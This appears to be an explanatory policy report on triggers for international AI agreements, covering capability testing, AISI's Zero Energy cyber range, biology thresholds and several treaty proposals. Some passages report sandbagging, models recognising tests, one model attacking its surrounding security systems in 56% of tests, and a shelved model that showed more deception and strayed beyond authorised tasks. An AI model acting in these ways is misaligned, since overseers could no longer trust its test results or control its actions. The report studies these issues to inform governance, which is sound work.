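Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. If a model succeeds in 12 out of 12 independent attempts, its true success rate is very likely above 78%, because 0.78¹² is only about 0.05. By the same arithmetic, a model that fails all 12 could still have a success rate of up to 22%. An attacker with 20 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once (1 − 0.78²⁰ ≈ 0.99).

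More attempts would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about the testers' skill. Better scaffolds and larger token budgets can greatly raise a score, and an attacker may find an approach the testers never tried. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several answers.

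Tests can also become less reliable when their answers enter the training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data had contained some of the answers, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39.0% on the new version. A legal trigger set at, say, 90% on the original test would have been met partly because of memorized answers. During the new test, the model still found and used two previously unknown flaws, so the lower score does not mean it was harmless.

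A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only because it recognises a test. OpenAI examined whether models given a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its developer intends, but a model that had learned to recognise such tests would produce the same result. Anthropic likewise warns in its report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and may have hidden abilities that it has missed.

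Sandbagging matters more for a capability trigger than for ordinary product testing, because a low score exempts the model from restrictions. Testers can respond by training the model to do its best, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or by looking for signs of deception inside the network. But neither method can prove that the model has no hidden capabilities.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range

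A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route that the testers had planted, but this one did not. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help.

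| Model | Completed runs | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 0 | – | – |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the task, in which the models began on an attacker's computer with network access but no login details. They had to take control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave them only this goal. To reach it, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

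The conditions favoured the models. AISI had the safeguards against hacking switched off. The computers ran automatic protection, but no security staff watched for intruders. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

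Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks but only 52% of tasks that required it to evade detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Alert defenders might therefore have stopped some of the attacks. Other test conditions may have lowered the results. AISI thinks that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

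OpenAI rates a model Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. AISI thinks its result supports the rating, mainly because of the condition about new attacks. Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different targets, so both findings may be correct, but their disagreement shows that the rating depends heavily on what counts as "hardened".

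*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its own safety findings on 17 November and released the model with tighter safeguards, reserving a more permissive version for vetted security specialists. AISI's results came out two weeks later. OpenAI's highest rating thus led to conditions on access rather than a ban, so the model was treated much less strictly than the 1946 board treated plutonium. AISI's result justifies strict control of the weights, since anyone who obtained them could remove the safeguards. It is weaker evidence of a catastrophic capability, because breaking into one small, unguarded network is far from causing mass deaths.

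### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching its lower weapons threshold, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). In November 2026 the company judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold.

The higher threshold concerns a well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. To meet it, a model would have to let such a team design, test and spread a new weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The harm would have to be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. Evaluators cannot safely test this by asking a team to try, so they have to infer the answer from written questions, harmless laboratory work and expert opinion.

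The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The tests may describe Mythos 5.2 accurately but give little warning about its successor, and an agreement would depend on that warning. Mowshowitz had earlier criticised OpenAI's framework, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, for covering only dangers that somebody has already named and can measure.

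High test scores can also overstate a model's danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. The models of that time did well on written biology tests, but 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not significant.

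The trial does not rule out a benefit from AI, because only about nine people completed the core set. A later analysis of the individual tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is also a weak argument for worrying less about current models, because the models it tested were more than a year older than Mythos 5.2 and its participants were novices, not the trained team that the higher threshold describes. It is still a strong argument against setting a trigger by exam scores alone.

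### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

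OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in hacking and released both. But GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its propensities, meaning what it tended to do without anyone asking. A rule based only on ability would have treated all three models alike.

Tests of propensity are relevant to accidents, where the operator means well but the model does not behave as intended. They are less useful against misuse, since anyone who obtains the weights can change a model's behaviour with a little fine-tuning. They are also easier to fool, because a model that recognises a test only has to behave well until the test ends. The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned product because of a test result. But OpenAI ran the tests and chose the standard itself, so it could have decided otherwise.

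### Whether states could agree on a trigger and check it

Governments would first have to agree on which abilities count as dangerous, and the companies' lists already differ. OpenAI has a threshold for hacking. Anthropic's policy has no separate one, although its models are also good at hacking. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and accepts that different parties may judge such arguments very differently.

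A government would have a reason to test its own company's model carelessly if it expected the company to lose from a positive result, and the results of a careless test look much like those of a model without the ability. Foreign inspectors would therefore need to run the tests themselves on a version of the model without safeguards, and confirm that it was otherwise the same model the developer was using. Few governments would want to let a rival's experts explore their best hacking system, and a thorough biology test could give those experts dangerous information.

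Companies have begun to try out some of the necessary arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in November 2026 in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, examined its models and safeguards in a secure environment on site. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes a network of national institutes with common methods. Testers would disclose which system they examined, what tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities and what resources they used. These practices would make results easier to compare, but assessing a company at its own invitation is very different from inspecting an unwilling state.

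OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, goes further and calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. The company suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way of tracking progress. It is a simple function of the loss:

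perplexity = e^L

L is the average loss per token, in units based on natural logarithms. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text and the same way of counting. But it mainly measures what pretraining provides, so a limit on perplexity would miss gains from post-training, like those between the Claude Sonnet models with almost the same pretraining loss. This is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests alongside it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company left open both the first threshold and the evidence needed to pass it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits. That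 is too harsh for a proposal meant as a starting point, but a government could not enforce it without numbers.

A trigger based on hacking ability looks the most feasible, since a computer can score the attempts and one run on the Zero Energy range cost a few hundred dollars. But the range took five months to build, and the first strong models to try it succeeded. An agreement would therefore need a permanent body to keep writing new tests, rather than a fixed list in an annex, much as the 1946 plan gave the international authority its own research laboratories.

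States could also treat every model above a compute threshold as dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise. This would give developers less reason to hide an ability by testing badly, because an inconclusive result would leave the restrictions in place. It would also restrict many harmless models, since developers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability.

### Regulating the developer instead

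In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, propose regulating the company as a whole instead of waiting for one of its models to reach a threshold. A feature of the developer, such as how much it spends on AI research and development, would trigger the regulation. Bank regulators similarly examine how a large bank manages its risks without approving every loan.

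The proposal deals well with the timing problem. A company's duties would begin before any of its models became dangerous, so nobody would have to predict which training run would produce an ability. The rules could also cover security, internal deployment and research, which a test of a single finished model largely misses. Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend heavily on its developers' choices, including how they train and test a model and whether they hold it back.

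Supervisors could also examine who does a company's testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. An outside supervisor could settle such a dispute by looking at the staff and their work.

Critics worry that developer-based thresholds would miss some developers of dangerous models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, advised against relying on generic features such as the number of employees. A small company can build a leading model, while a huge company in another industry may do little with AI. Spending on AI research is a better measure than headcount, but it would still miss a university that trained a dangerous biological model for $19,000, or a small firm that removed the safeguards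 from a strong open-weight model. Companies might also split their work among subsidiaries or partners, so the rule would have to count them together.

Another problem with regulating the developer is that it leaves open which activities to forbid. A large company writes ordinary software as well as training its strongest models, so a regulator who wanted to ban some of its work would still need a line based on compute, capability or type of activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore works best for duties such as disclosure, security and audits.

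The difficulty is greater between states, because the most worrying developer might be a government laboratory or a company working closely with its country's military. A national regulator can fine a private firm or withdraw its licence, but it is unlikely to do either to its own government's weapons programme. Other countries would still need inspectors who could see what that programme was building.

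## Complete proposals for what to control and what to leave free

Neither training compute nor tested ability sorts every stage of AI development correctly, so the more detailed proposals for an agreement combine several rules. They differ on what to leave free. For example, one would ban publishing better training methods, while another would require it. The proposals reflect different views on how long the world needs to make advanced AI safe, and on whether to worry more about a system escaping control or people misusing one.

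### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely. They think that could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

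| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training from 10²² FLOP up to those limits | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared, monitored sites |
| Research on better general-purpose training, decentralised training or faster AI chips | Banned or monitored |
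| Research on single applications, such as medical diagnosis | Free |
| Running existing models | Free, though large clusters remain under monitoring |

The draft has its own version of the 1946 "red light". Under it, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so governments would not have to argue about the developer's intentions. The draft's list of dangerous activities also includes early steps, much as the 1946 board included mining.

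Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore set the ban's threshold slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in August 2025. They base the chip limit on the training limits. By their estimate, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

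The restrictions on research are meant to keep the compute limits effective. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. Inspectors could interview these people, and would also check that monitored training runs used only methods from an approved list. Prompting is not restricted because it leaves the weights unchanged, and most scaffolding would presumably be unrestricted for the same reason.

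The draft's limits are already out of date. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, an equally capable model would now take about 5 × 10²³, half the draft's limit. The limit on further training also allows considerable improvement. At the rates used in the first section, R1's reinforcement learning took roughly 10²³ FLOP, so inspectors could approve a run nearly as large on the strongest model in existence. The technical body could lower the limits, and in an emergency its director could lower them immediately for up to thirty days.

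Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would give up useful new models, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and a government could abuse its power to monitor researchers. They reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would also allow narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed. Such attacks could start a war. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, as Scher and colleagues report many experts do, has reason to accept a great deal of disruption, but someone who thinks the chance is tiny has much less reason to.

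### When existing models are dangerous to run

Scher and colleagues admit that banning large training runs while leaving existing models unrestricted is safe only if those models are harmless enough. If someone has already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm when run, or that could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference too. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were obviously capable of advancing the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than dangerous work by an existing one, and that checking how chips are used might become impossible as models improved.

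By December 2026 the division looks much less secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's hardest simulated network falls short of a catastrophic capability, but the condition about automation is closer to being met. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026. Negotiators could argue that this is or is not "substantial" automation, but they could not assume that every model existing on the day of signing was safe to leave free.

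The chip limit has a similar gap, because Scher and colleagues chose it with training in mind. Sixteen H100s outside any monitored site have enough memory to run a model with a trillion parameters. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, they would take only about 18 hours to process 50 million tokens, the larger budget in AISI's tests of short hacking tasks.

A revised draft could sort existing models by ability and leave weak ones unrestricted. Strong models could run only at monitored sites, with secured weights and working safeguards, and could not be used for AI research. This would be far more intrusive than the original draft, because inspectors would need to know what people were asking the models to do as well as whether the chips were being used for training.

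Such a rule could not control the use of models whose weights were already public. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027. An agreement to control the use of models this capable would have to block the release of their weights before then.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its proposal, Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The story is a recommendation, not a forecast. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write parts of the plan, reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

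Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A lets companies keep training stronger models, in the audited centres and under a capability ceiling that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s the companies would stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use these models to work on making superintelligence safe. Until that work succeeded, safety would depend mainly on containment. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying out the weights would take decades, and models from other companies and countries would monitor for suspicious behaviour.

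The two schemes differ most on research. Under Plan A, the centres that train frontier models would publish their network designs, training methods and safety techniques, while centres that serve customers would stay private, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *total research transparency would be nice*, calls this openness the plan's main way of deciding what to regulate. Governments would see all AI research and then discuss, and perhaps ban, whatever worried them. Openness would also make it harder for one company to build a secret lead.

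Scher and colleagues would ban the sharing of much of the same research. Plan A tries to limit the danger of openness by having most progress come from larger training runs, which inspectors can see, instead of from better algorithms. That would work if most gains appear only at large scale, as some evidence on algorithmic progress suggests, but it would fail if someone published a method for training a dangerous model on ordinary computers.

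Astral Codex Ten also explains why Plan A does not simply halt progress. Arms agreements tend not to last. Russia suspended the New START treaty on nuclear weapons in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Hardware also improves, and a government might use its hidden chips to train a military AI. AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. But if a country had 10 million chips, to take a number for illustration, 150,000 could stay hidden, enough to finish the first section's 400-billion-parameter training run in about eleven days. Plan A's openness would also give the hidden project everyone else's latest methods.

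Another weakness is that the plan leaves a large stock of computing power in place. The rules would keep those chips from speeding up AI research, but a government that abandoned the rules could redirect them quickly. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson calls this stock "dry tinder". The essay suggests a version of the plan that limits compute more and algorithms less, which would also be easier to enforce. MIRI's draft has a milder form of this problem, because it too lets existing chips keep running.

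### A treaty that pauses only risky models

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would ban nothing in advance. Training above a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. National AI safety institutes would also evaluate the model at intervals during development. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, its government would have to pause the work. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would need to include both the United States and China.

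A conditional treaty restricts much less of the harmless work than a fixed ban does. Governments could also build it from things they already have, such as safety institutes, outside audits and cloud companies' records of their customers. It could start before governments agree on how likely a catastrophe is, because they would only have to agree to look at the evidence.

The treaty's success would depend on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and they describe two responses. One researcher wants tests that would persuade almost anyone that a model was dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. The trial with novices described in the previous section came fairly close to this but did not settle the question. Others want developers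 to prove that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues lean towards the second response, since the institutes would have to be convinced that the risk was acceptable. With the methods of 2026, a strict institute might approve hardly any strong models, and the treaty would then work much like a ban.

The level of the threshold is also undecided. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals would start international oversight at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes set the threshold and decide what the total should include.

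### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter asking for the means to slow automated AI development, but it did not specify which activities to restrict. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower improvement in AI models so that safety work had time to catch up, and for coordination with China alongside continued controls on chip exports.

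On 30 November Amodei followed this with an outline for American legislation. Lifland (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

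Amodei emphasizes developers' choices, whereas the 1946 test sets the operator's intentions aside. His outline makes one clear exception, because he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their own successors, which would build theirs, without human intervention or understanding. This might soon happen, so he proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones, and that an agency be able to extend the period.

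Lifland supports the wait but expects one of that length to achieve little. In AI Futures Project's modelling, a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed a training run. Lifland estimates that this six-week delay gains only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because research continues in the meantime.

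The deeper disagreement is about how much time safety work needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international deal. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. American law could provide much of the extra caution needed if a year or two is enough, but a country that slowed down alone would lose its lead long before finishing a decade of safety work.

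Critics also doubt that the proposal should come from Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself. The November outline partly addresses this by giving the government power to block training and releases. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The American arrangements are voluntary for now. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reported that the September 2026 accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

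### Governing uses and building resilience

People who think most of the danger comes from how AI is used would leave training and research free. Governments would punish harmful acts, regulate the use of AI in sensitive settings such as hospitals, and strengthen defences against attackers. They could fix software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare health services for an epidemic.

Unlike every treaty described above, this approach can work against models no agreement covers. Repairing a flaw stops attackers from exploiting it, whether they use a published model, a stolen one or no AI at all. A country can also start alone, without trusting a rival or opening its data centres to inspectors.

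Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, are much cheaper than any defence. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have an advantage at first. A small example is the open-weight model that turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. Scher and colleagues also argue that superintelligence could invent kinds of attack that nobody had prepared for.

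Supporters of resilience, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. AI's rapid progress in hacking during 2026 is a reason not to rely on this, although its slow spread through hospitals and other careful organisations is consistent with their view. Resilience is a weak substitute for controls on engineered pathogens or loss of control, but it would still be needed alongside the treaties. For example, MIRI's draft leaves training below 10²² FLOP unrestricted, which is more than enough for the fine-tuning that restored filtered biological knowledge in experiments. MIRI also lists stronger critical infrastructure among the things the world should build during a halt.

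### How free activities depend on controlled ones

The schemes divide the work of developing AI as follows:

| Scheme | Banned | Licensed or watched | Free | Reason for the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The largest training runs and some research | Medium training runs and large chip clusters | Small runs and use of existing models | Nobody can predict which run will be too dangerous |
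| Plan A | Models above a rising ceiling | Data centres with AI chips | Publishing methods and serving customers | Slow, visible progress is safer than a secret race |
| Conditional treaty | Nothing in advance | Training above a threshold not yet chosen | Work below the threshold | Audits can identify unacceptable risks |
| Amodei's outline | Using a much stronger model for AI research in its first 60 to 90 days | Frontier training, internal use and release | Most other work | Risk depends on how developers build AI |
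| Rules on use | Harmful acts | Sensitive settings | Training and research | Most danger arises when people apply AI |

Under the 1946 plan, safe reactors would have used fuel from dangerous plants run by an international authority. Many harmless uses of AI have a similar dependence. A hospital that fine-tunes a model, or a shop that uses one for a chatbot, may rely on a pretraining run that an agreement would class as dangerous.

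MIRI's draft would stop the dangerous training runs and let everyone keep using existing models. This would sacrifice less than closing the nuclear plants would have, because models, unlike reactor fuel, are not used up and can be copied. Users could also add recent facts by fine-tuning, but they would miss future improvements, and defenders would have to rely on older models. The draft reduces this loss by letting the technical body approve larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

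Plan A, the conditional treaty and Amodei's outline would let the dangerous activity continue under supervision. Some earlier proposals, described by Scholefield and colleagues, are even closer to the 1946 plan. They would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models with more than 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP, and the laboratory could then supply others. One of these proposals would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP even at the joint laboratory. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues themselves propose would not exempt such a laboratory.

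International ownership dealt with the main danger of a plutonium plant, because plutonium becomes a bomb only if someone decides to make one. Shared ownership of an AI laboratory would similarly reduce the risk that one country misused a model, but it would not prevent the laboratory's own staff from losing control of it. Governments that mainly fear misuse could therefore run the dangerous stages jointly, while those that mainly fear loss of control have more reason to stop those stages.

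Resilience also depends on dangerous activities, because the strong models that defenders use to find flaws come from the largest training runs. A complete ban would deprive defenders of better tools, while attackers could still use published models. This is an argument for keeping some strong models in supervised use and for slowing the release of weights before slowing anything else.

### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

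None of the international schemes is in force. The two governments whose participation matters most have begun to discuss AI, but in much more general terms.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November.

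The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

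These commitments cover communication and military use. They do not limit training, research or the publication of weights, or open any data centre to foreign inspectors. In the gradual path MIRI sketches towards its agreement, the countries first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. They then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. The incident channel is a small part of that second step. Joint control of chips, on which both MIRI's draft and Plan A rely, is still much further off. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.
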